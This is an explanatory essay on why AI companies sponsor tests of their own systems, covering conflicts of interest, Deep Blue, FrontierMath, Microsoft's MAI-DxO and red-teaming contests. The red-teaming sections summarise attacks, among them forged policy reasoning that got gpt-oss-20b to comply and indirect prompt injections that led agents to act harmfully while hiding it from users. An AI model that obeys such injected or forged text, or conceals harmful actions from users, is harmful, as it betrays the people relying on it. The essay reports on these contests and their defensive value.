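# Why AI companies pay for tests of their own systems: conflicts of interest, publicity and safeguards

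## What a company-sponsored test is, and what counts as a conflict of interest

A company-sponsored test of an AI system is one that a company supports with money, compute credits (prepaid use of its models) or access to its models, and in which the company's own system is, or may be, tested. The company is the test's sponsor. These tests include sets of exam-style questions, contests with prizes, matches against human champions and studies in a company's own laboratory. Many serve as capability demonstrations, which are public tests or results that someone presents as evidence of what an AI system can do.

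People outside the company rely on such results because they have few other ways to learn what its systems can do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps who produces test scores and who acts on them. Customers use scores as a stand-in for abilities they cannot assess directly. Regulators cannot assess those abilities directly either, so they work from public scores, incident reports and press coverage. Investors put money into the systems that score well. The way a company arranges a test can therefore affect decisions made well outside the research community.

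### Five roles

Every test involves five roles. The sponsor pays. The organiser chooses the tasks, sets the rules and runs the event. The entrant submits the system being tested, the judge scores it, and the audience reads the result and acts on it.

One body can hold several of these roles without harm. A driving-test agency, for example, both runs and marks the test, but it gains nothing when a particular learner passes. Problems arise when the entrant takes on a second role. An entrant that is also the sponsor can choose which tests to fund and stop funding those that embarrass it. If it organises the test as well, it may know the tasks in advance, and it sets the conditions and decides whether there will be a second round. An entrant that judges can settle doubtful answers in its own favour, perhaps without noticing.

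Payment can make the roles less separate even when different bodies formally hold them. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from, or sell services to, the companies whose systems they evaluate. Some tests separate the roles more, such as First Proof, in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems.

### Six common arrangements

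| Arrangement | Roles the company usually holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning a benchmark | Sponsor and entrant | FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from the research group Epoch AI |
| Funding a prize contest | Sponsor, and entrant when its own model is the target | OpenAI's 2025 contest for finding flaws in its model gpt-oss-20b |
| Giving compute credits | Sponsor and entrant | Anthropic's programme of free credits for outside safety researchers |
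| Entering a human competition | Entrant | Google DeepMind at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Running an in-house study | Sponsor, organiser and entrant, sometimes judge | Google's comparison of its medical chatbot AMIE with primary-care doctors |
| Paying an outside evaluator | Sponsor and entrant | OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, whose paid members probe its models for dangerous behaviour |

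A company has the least control over a test when it enters a competition that other people designed for humans, and the most when it runs the study itself. Compute credits create a continuing tie to the company if a research group will need more of them next year, even though they look like the mildest form of support. Some AI companies also let outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.

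### Terms used in testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) count such a set as a benchmark only if a research community has adopted it as a shared standard.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. A contaminated model can appear to work out an answer that it is only reproducing from that data. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found more than 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4 filled in hidden answer options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, in 57% of cases, far more often than it could have by guessing.

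The usual defence is a held-out set, test items that the organiser keeps secret from the companies being tested. This secrecy is hard to maintain because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the questions there. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a strict rule of thumb that a test should be treated as leaked once anyone shares its data online or sends it to a model, which means a held-out set can be used only once.

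A harness is software that calls a model repeatedly, splits a task into steps and checks the work. The same model can score differently with and without a harness, so a score measures the model and harness together.

### Conflict of interest

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for research on their own products. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), the Harvard scholar Dennis Thompson defined a conflict as "a set of conditions" in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

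The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, drew on Thompson's work in a 2009 report but removed the ambiguity of "tends to", which a reader could take as a claim about how people with conflicts usually behave. Under the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, someone has a conflict when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their professional judgement or actions in a matter of primary interest. The conflict exists whether or not that influence occurs.

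In a test of an AI system, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the system can do. The secondary interests include revenue, the share price and the careers of the people who built the system. These aims are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh accuracy in a decision that ought to serve it. Rules usually focus on money because, according to the Institute, it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, though not necessarily more corrupting.

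Outsiders cannot tell whether money influenced a study. People with a conflict often say they would never let it sway them, and they may be right, but a study involves many small decisions, and they may not fully know their own motives. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) also considers a better argument, that people should judge the results and ignore the finances. Thompson answers that most of the people a result affects cannot judge it, and that experts may manage to do so only after the damage is done. The argument is stronger for some AI results than for most drug trials, since anyone with the skill can check a published proof or replay a chess game, but it is very weak for a score on questions that outsiders are not allowed to see.

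Bias is a systematic error in the result, and it can arise without a conflict of interest or bad intent. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many academic fields. They say its organisers chose five models and kept only the questions that all five failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A new model of equal ability makes its mistakes on different questions, so it gets some of the remaining ones right and looks better than it is. For an extreme example, suppose that models A and B can each solve half of all the tasks in a field, and the organiser keeps only tasks that A solves and B fails. A scores 100% and B scores zero, although neither is the stronger model.

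A conflict of interest can also exist without any demonstrated bias. Sculley and colleagues did their work at Kaggle, a company that hosts AI competitions, and they argue that the field should treat such competitions as its gold standard. Their employer stands to gain if readers agree. That is a reason to read the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Misconduct is a breach of the rules of honest research, as when a company deliberately trains a model on a benchmark's answers and then reports the score as if the model had never seen them. Thompson insists on separating misconduct from conflicts of interest, arguing that once a gift or a stock option has actually distorted someone's judgement, the case is no longer simply a conflict of interest and may be scientific misconduct or bribery. Accusing someone of misconduct requires evidence of what they did, whereas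 knowing who paid whom and who decided what is enough to establish a conflict of interest.

The summary of Spevick's article suggests that researchers may have to turn down otherwise acceptable ties with industry to avoid "even the perception" of a conflict. Thompson rejects that standard, arguing that every conflict is a matter of how things look to people who cannot see the decision-maker's motives. In Thompson's view, treating "apparent" conflicts as a separate class suggests that other conflicts begin only when someone has actually let an outside interest influence a decision. It also exposes proper conduct to the suspicions of uninformed people.

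Thompson and the Institute of Medicine both grade the severity of a conflict on two scales. The first is the likelihood of undue influence, which rises with the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The second is the seriousness of the possible harm, which depends on the value of the primary interest, the number of people the decision affects, and how far anyone independent can review it. Discretion matters a great deal in AI testing. A judge has almost none when scoring a multiple-choice benchmark with a fixed answer key, but has plenty of room to be generous when scoring a long written argument.

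A conflict can also be worth accepting. The Institute's example is a scientist who holds the patent on a promising treatment and whose help may be needed to run an early trial safely. AI companies are often in a similar position because only they can run their unreleased models, and they may fund tests that would otherwise not happen. In such cases it is usually sensible to keep the test and limit what the sponsor controls.

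### IBM, Deep Blue and Kasparov

IBM's chess match of May 1997 is an early example of one company holding several roles. IBM had built a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to play chess, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. Deep Blue won the six-game rematch 3½–2½, with a prize fund of $1.1 million. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million and that IBM's share price rose by more than $10 to a record. They write that IBM "bought the right" to play Kasparov, whereas a human challenger would have had to come through qualifying matches. Without IBM's money, the match might never have taken place.

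IBM sponsored, organised and competed in the 1997 match. Kasparov, in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an article for *TIME* magazine, called the company "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor of the event", but "arbitrator" overstates its role. Comeau, in *On the scene with Deep Blue II*, reported that Monty Newborn was responsible for the umpires and the appeals board. Newborn was a computer scientist at McGill University who chaired the computer chess committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. But Schaeffer and Plaat noted that IBM paid all the impartial officials, though they made clear that they did not doubt the officials' integrity. This arrangement was a conflict of interest, even without a finding of bias. Schaeffer and Plaat added that it had not troubled Kasparov in 1996, when he won. That comparison is a little unfair to him, because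 Comeau names Newborn as the organiser of the 1996 match.

The officials had little discretion over the score, whoever paid them, because the moves were public and a player's resignation ends a game. But outsiders could not check how the machine chose its moves. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up an immediate gain for a quiet bishop move that Kasparov thought no computer would make, and later it overlooked a line that would have let him draw. He suggested that a human had intervened and asked for printouts of the machine's calculations. When his article appeared, about two weeks after the match, he still had not received the full set.

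Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer-chess researchers, found nothing mysterious in the move. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on it instead of its normal three. Its first choice looked worse as it searched further ahead, while the bishop move kept the advantage without giving Kasparov compensation. The drawing line was slightly deeper than it searched. They called the accusation unsubstantiated, and their explanation is much more likely to be right. IBM later put the logs on the internet, but in May 1997 Kasparov had to rely on the company's account.

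Deep Blue also crashed during play, and its operators restarted it. In a later interview, *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, Kasparov recalled that this happened more than once and that he had no control over what the operators did. When asked whether they might have altered the program, he said "we don't know", and added that he had long since made peace with IBM.

Deep Blue's strength was even harder to establish. The match had only six games, Deep Blue won by one point, and Kasparov lost the last game because of a known opening blunder on his seventh move. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played better chess but wasted his chances, and that Deep Blue had not yet shown it could beat other leading grandmasters. Kasparov proposed a ten-game rematch run by an independent organiser. Before it began, he wanted to see the logs of ten games between Deep Blue and a neutral opponent.

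In October 1997, Keene's *Blue funk* reported that IBM had turned down the request and retired the machine. A spokeswoman said the company and its scientists wanted to move on to "other grand challenges", according to a Reuters report reproduced on the chess-history page *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's main programmers, later gave a different reason for the lack of a further match. He wrote in an open letter, described in the chess column *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000), that Kasparov had in effect backed down from his own challenge.

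## What companies gain by paying for tests of their own systems

IBM valued the publicity from its 1997 chess match at more than 450 times the prize fund. Few sponsored tests bring such a large return, but AI companies fund them for much the same reason. Their customers want evidence about a product that they can't easily judge for themselves.

### The buyer's problem

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality well even after using it, as with a car repair. Dave and colleagues apply the term to what AI models can do. For example, a law firm that uses a model to review contracts won't know which clauses the model missed unless it pays a lawyer to reread the contracts. The seller's praise is little help, because a company with a poor model would praise it too. A test that a poor model would probably fail is better evidence.

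Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the relation between a model's score and its quality as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the published score and q is the quality that outsiders cannot observe. Systematic error, such as the boost a model gets from leaked questions, is ξ, and random noise is ε. B is the validity of the benchmark, and a more valid benchmark has less noise in its scores. Buyers care about q, but a sponsor gains from a high s whether it comes from quality, systematic error or noise.

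### Sales, press coverage and investment

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) calls benchmarks an important marketing tool and says that labs that top a well-known one receive praise, downloads, citations and public trust. One of its examples is OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of its o3 model, which advertised the model partly through its score on FrontierMath, the benchmark OpenAI had paid for. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for mental-health chatbots, says that a company that releases a model and a new test together can signal that it is ahead of its competitors, especially if its model comes top. The company may also need a new test because its model has outgrown the old ones or has abilities they never covered.

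Companies' spending also suggests that they value high scores. Wohnig and colleagues cite reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark.

A sponsor can get some publicity before a test produces any results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a model from Reflection AI, one of the smaller model developers, says the company is co-sponsoring a security contest "to support the safety ecosystem". The report calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind to date, but describes it as still under way and gives no results. The contest offered less prize money than one OpenAI ran in 2025, $300,000 compared with $500,000.

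The link to fundraising is plausible but harder to document. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares (*Form S-1*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as showing that the company has raised $141 billion and has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. PitchBook analysts calculated in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) that a $965 billion valuation would require annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. Investors who buy at that price are relying on models that don't exist yet, and a striking test result is one of the few pieces of evidence they can look at today.

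Some of the people who write the tests also see a link between high scores and investment. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes helping to write problems for the second round of First Proof and says there is no money in solving mathematics problems, "only the glory of boasting about IMO gold medals, and then an IPO". (The IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.) This is a mathematician's opinion, not evidence about how investors behave. Dave and colleagues assume in their simulation of the industry that capital flows towards high scorers, so their results aren't evidence of it either. IBM's record share price in 1997 is closer to real evidence, but it covers only one company in one week.

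### Recruits, hard problems and free credits

Contests help companies find people to hire. Gray Swan, which hosts contests in attacking AI models, tells participants in *Proving Ground*, its set of practice challenges, that the tasks mirror the skills "our sponsors look for when hiring or contracting red-teamers" (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking software agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. On its relaunched platform, the company offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to work on paid tests. Gilbert repeats gossip that AI companies have hired prominent mathematicians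 away from top departments, but doesn't say that any of those hires began with a test.

Developers also need hard problems for their own use. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question separates the best systems from one another only if its difficulty is close to what those systems can do, because they all pass much easier questions and all fail much harder ones. As systems improve, the useful questions become harder to write, fewer people can write them, and the cost rises faster than the difficulty. A company needs such questions to tell whether its next system is better than its current one and to guide development, so it has good reason to pay for new ones even if nobody outside the company ever sees the scores.

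Experts sometimes charge very little for this work. Gilbert's group prepared around 20 research-level problems and discussed whether the authors should be paid, since mathematicians usually do such work for only travel and food. Gilbert calls the data "incredibly valuable".

Free credits work partly as a sales tool. Recipients learn the company's tools and may build their work around them. Gilbert, a mathematician, enjoyed trying "bleeding edge models that I'm not paying for right now", using a budget that First Proof provided, but it is unclear how often such trials lead to sales. A company usually values the credits at list price, but they cost it less to supply. PitchBook's analysts estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, credits with a list price of $1,000 would cost the company about $560 to supply, or less if its servers would otherwise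 stand idle, and more if the free use displaced paying customers.

Offering free use of its models can also give a company data, because it may see what skilled people ask and where the answers go wrong. First Proof's organisers guarded against this by sending their problems through a service with a policy of zero data retention. The drawback was that the models made no web searches in this mode, and some invented references.

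Researchers who test commercial systems have begun to disclose whether vendors gave them credits. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven business AI systems, states that no vendor supplied credits, discounts, free use or early access.

### Standing with governments

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, co-sponsored two of Gray Swan's contests alongside AI companies. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the full data from the more recent contest. Both advise governments that might regulate AI, though neither is a regulator itself, and a company that joins such a contest meets their staff as a partner. The results may also help a company meet legal requirements. Dave and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to use standardised protocols to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and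 a company with a record of outside testing is probably better prepared to do so. None of this shows that a sponsor has received gentler treatment in return.

Some sponsors say they pay for tests partly to educate the public. Microsoft ran a prize contest in which people attacked an email assistant's defences, and Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) says one reason was to teach the wider community about such attacks in a safe setting.

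### Paying strangers to find flaws

Companies pay for tests partly to learn where their systems fail, and this is the easiest motive to defend. Many companies run bug bounties. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's programmes, defines these as rewards a firm offers to outsiders who find bugs in its systems, with the aim of improving security. AI companies now offer similar rewards for finding faults in a model's behaviour, and also pay for open contests.

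OpenAI ran the largest of the contests described here in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. It offered ten prizes of $50,000 each. The contest page, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), names seven judges. Three came from OpenAI, one each came from Anthropic, the UK institute and the research organisation Apollo Research, and the page gives no employer for the seventh. The judges scored each flaw on how severe, widespread, new and reproducible it was, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). Those criteria leave a lot to judgement, so it matters that OpenAI's staff were a minority on the panel.

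The contest found real problems, and entrants described them in public write-ups. ndurner, one of the teams that presented at the closing workshop, reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, though the contest page lists only 207. The same account singles out an attack by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who added invented reasoning about an invented policy to a request, such as a note saying that users with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. The model complied. When the pair examined its internal activity, the forged text looked like the model's own reasoning about policy. The attack also worked on o4-mini, so the contest exposed a weakness in one of OpenAI's commercial models as well as in the free model being tested.

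Gray Swan's contests compare models from several companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes, sponsored by the UK institute and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Automated systems judged each attack first, and the UK institute's experts heard appeals. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

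A later contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3.2%, succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second automated judge scored its reply.

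The organisers published the rates by name, from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors, but none is listed as working for Google, whose model did worst. The organisers disguised the models' names differently for each contestant, so contestants probably could not have favoured one company. But AI companies helped design the scenarios, which could suit some models better than others.

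The published material reports how often each model failed but leaves out most of the attacks that worked. Gray Swan released its testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, after checking that none of the 95 worked on the closed models. Each partner company received the successful attacks on its own models and on the open models.

Other programmes are more private. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer five dangerous biology questions (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). It doubled the reward in July and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In an Anthropic bounty, an estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking one defence, or more than two years of full-time work, according to *Constitutional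 Classifiers* (2025). The estimate of hours depends on participants' own reports, and the plausible range is 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic later raised its top reward to $35,000 (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). For ordinary software flaws, OpenAI now pays as much as $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026).

A system's flaws exist whether or not there is a contest, and a company would much rather hear about one from a contestant than from a criminal, even if the results are embarrassing. Outsiders also try things that employees don't. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Prizes are also cheap, because the sponsor pays only for attacks that work and gets the failed ones free.

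The embarrassment of a bad result is also often mild. When every model in a contest fails, a sponsor whose model fails least can present the result as a success. The working attacks usually stay private. This is reasonable because publishing them would help criminals, but it also protects the company's reputation, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters.

### The sponsor's bet

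A small model shows how much publication matters to a sponsor. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not an estimate for any company. Suppose a test succeeds with probability p and a success is worth B to the sponsor. A failure that becomes public does harm L, and the chance that a failure becomes public is λ. If the test costs c, sponsoring it pays when

pB − (1 − p)λL > c

In a hypothetical case, a sponsor pays $1 million for a test that its system has a 30% chance of passing. Success would bring the sponsor $10 million, and a failure that became public would do $8 million of harm. The expected gain from success is therefore $3 million. If every failure becomes public, the expected harm is 0.7 × $8 million = $5.6 million, and the sponsor can expect to lose $3.6 million after paying for the test. If only one failure in ten becomes public, the expected harm falls to $0.56 million and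 the sponsor can expect to gain $1.44 million.

| Chance that a failure becomes public (λ) | Net return when p = 0.3 | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 36% |
| 0.1 | +1.44 | 17% |

Control over publication can therefore make a test worth sponsoring when it otherwise wouldn't be, without any change to the model or the test. A company can get that control by withholding a bad score or by signing a contract that gives it a say over what the tester publishes. A company that must publish everything will sponsor only tests it has at least an even chance of passing. If it can withhold most failures, it will also sponsor tests it is likely to fail, and the public will hear mainly about the ones it passed.

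The formula leaves out two things, which have opposite effects. The first is that B depends on what the audience knows. Buyers who realise that a sponsor can hide failures should be less impressed by its successes. In the example with λ = 0.1, the bet stops being worthwhile once a success is worth less than 5.2 instead of 10. A sceptical audience could therefore make secrecy unprofitable, but only if it knows about the secrecy, which it often doesn't.

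The calculation also omits the value of learning about a flaw. If each failure teaches the company something worth K, the sponsor gains an extra (1 − p)K on average, and the bet is worthwhile even with full publicity if K is more than about 5.1. K could easily be that large for a company about to give millions of people an agent that can read their email and spend their money. Publicity may also do less harm than L if someone else would have exposed the flaw anyway. Both points apply to OpenAI's contest. Anyone could download gpt-oss-20b and attack it, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the model's flaws secret and good reason to learn about them early.

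### Would the tests exist without company money?

Weedon (2025), a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, asks in the essay *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* whether OpenAI's contest was real safety work or "sophisticated accountability theater". The contest rewarded only new flaws, and Weedon found it unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about and whether it had fixed them. The contest also emphasised risks such as deception by the model over harms that people already report, such as misinformation or unhealthy attachments to chatbots. In effect, OpenAI decided which risks counted in a contest it sponsored. Weedon nonetheless commends OpenAI for inviting outsiders in and calls the contest meaningful progress.

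The obvious test of whether companies want more than publicity is whether they fix what testers find, and Weedon asked for a report on this. Fredrikson told Kahn that the companies have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, when skilled contestants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. This is not independent evidence, because Fredrikson's company sells testing to those developers, but it comes from someone who has watched the attacks for two years. Publicity also explains the companies' announcements better than it explains their private bounties, since it is hard to see why a company that wanted only publicity would pay for thousands of hours of attacks under non-disclosure agreements.

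The main argument for company funding is that tests would otherwise get too little money. Esposito and Zhang argue formally that whoever produces a good benchmark captures only a fraction of its value to society, because everyone can use the scores, and so invests less than would be best for everyone. Suppose a test would be worth $10 million to the public and cost $2 million to build, but its maker could earn only $1 million from it. Nobody would build it for those earnings alone, but a company that also expected $3 million worth of publicity and knowledge would. Other funders exist, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that organisations that assess AI companies generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from those companies.

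This argument is strong for some tests and weak for others. The 2025 agent contest was already running when money from Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped raise the prize pool to $170,000, according to Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*. Their support made the contest bigger, but it would have gone ahead without them. A modest comparison can also be cheap. Running all eleven systems in *IBIB* cost $245.99, not counting the researchers' time, and their employer, Iterate.ai, paid for it. The study avoided the vendors' money, but it still had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed, because Iterate.ai sells AI systems that compete with several of those it ranked.

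An outside funder would struggle to replace the companies' cooperation. Several of the 22 models in the 2025 contest were unreleased, and contestants could attack them only because their developers had agreed.

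## How a sponsor can shape a test before it is run

If a test depends on a company's cooperation, the company can set terms for it, and usually does so before anyone runs the test. The sponsor may influence which tasks the test contains, whom its system has to beat, who sees the questions early, who owns them and who may talk about the deal. The organiser may also hope for more of the sponsor's money. Most of this can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

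### The choice of task

A sponsor can favour its own system by paying for a test of what that system does well. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. If OpenAI had paid for a mathematics test and Anthropic for a programming test, each could have truthfully announced that its system won. A sponsor can make such a choice without bad intent, because companies tend to measure the abilities they are working on.

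The choice of task also determines which mistakes a test can detect. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO on 304 medical cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They took consecutive cases, so they couldn't pick the ones that suited their system. But the journal chooses difficult, instructive cases, and none of the patients was healthy. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses disease in people who don't have it (false positives).

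That gap could matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease, and that a system finds 8 of them but also wrongly diagnoses the disease in 5% of the other 990, needlessly alarming about 50 people. The system would score 80% on a test that included only the sick patients, and none of the false alarms would be counted.

### The choice of comparison group

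MAI-DxO's best-known result depended on which doctors it was compared with and what they were allowed to use. Each case began with a two- or three-sentence summary. The doctor or AI system could then ask questions and order tests, and a separate language model with the full case file revealed a finding only when asked for it. Another model marked the final diagnosis against the published one, using a scale physicians wrote. The researchers also added up the cost of the tests.

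MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the costs. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly at about $2,400 per case. Its most accurate version reached 85.5%, at $7,184 per case.

The human comparison came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They diagnosed an average of 19.9% of the 56 most recent cases correctly, at an average cost of $2,963 per case, and the best of them reached 41%. Press coverage included *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times* (Mikhail, 2025), which ran in *Fortune* with a headline about an AI tool four times more accurate than doctors.

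Microsoft had told the physicians not to use search engines, AI models or any other outside resource. Nori and colleagues explain that the original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answers. They chose generalists because no specialist would have covered all the fields the cases came from. Both decisions are defensible, but they made the doctors look worse than they would in practice. A working doctor can open a textbook, ask a colleague or refer a suspected cancer to an oncologist. The ban on references also disadvantaged the doctors more than the AI, because a language model has already been trained on a large amount of medical text.

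The doctors also saw 56 cases while the AI systems were tested on all 304, but this probably didn't work in Microsoft's favor, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

Microsoft's later study, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026, included doctors who could use references. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the figures for both conditions.

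| | 2025 preprint | October 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 80% (85.5% at its most accurate setting) | 83% |
| Generalists without references | 20% | 22% |
| Generalists with textbooks and internet search | Not tested | 36% |
| Emergency cases | Not tested | MAI-DxO 80%, physicians 47% |

With references, the doctors scored 14 percentage points higher, and the AI's advantage fell from nearly four times to 2.3 times, so Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Microsoft deserves credit for running the fairer comparison and publishing a less flattering ratio. But 박 relays a point from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, and the study included neither. Nori and colleagues had themselves asked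 in 2025 whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team.

In the 2025 tests, Microsoft's harness added little to the accuracy of OpenAI's o3. The model scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with the harness and no limit on spending, a gain small enough to be chance, although the harness cut the cost of diagnostic tests by about 40%. Most of the fourfold lead over doctors therefore came from o3. The harness helped weaker models more. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's coverage, also attributes much of the improvement in the 2026 study to stronger underlying models. Microsoft published the comparison with o3, but a fourfold lead over doctors makes a better headline than a three-point gain over the underlying model.

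### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians had written. No existing model could solve more than about 2% of them.

Such a benchmark is expensive to build. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI would hold out. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

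Epoch AI asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had scored 25.2%. On the same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying for their work. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to an account summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI said its contract allowed it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, but that it had not done so systematically.

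The details came out in January 2025, after one of Epoch AI's contractors complained publicly. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the organisation should have pushed harder to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch AI then published the terms and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

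### Early access to the questions

OpenAI is known to have funded FrontierMath, owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions, but it was only ever suspected of training o3 on them or using them to guide o3's development. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems for training. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the reported score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

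The dates also make extensive training on the whole set less likely. OpenAI used a 180-problem version dated 26 November 2024, according to a version history on systems-analysis.ru. That was 24 days before the announcement, but OpenAI may have received many of the problems earlier.

Early access can also raise a score without any misconduct. A team that can run a test every week will tend to keep the changes that raise its score, even if nobody puts test questions into the training data. Questions can also get into that data by accident. Access gave OpenAI an advantage over its rivals even if it did nothing wrong, because it could study its own failures on the problems and they could not study theirs.

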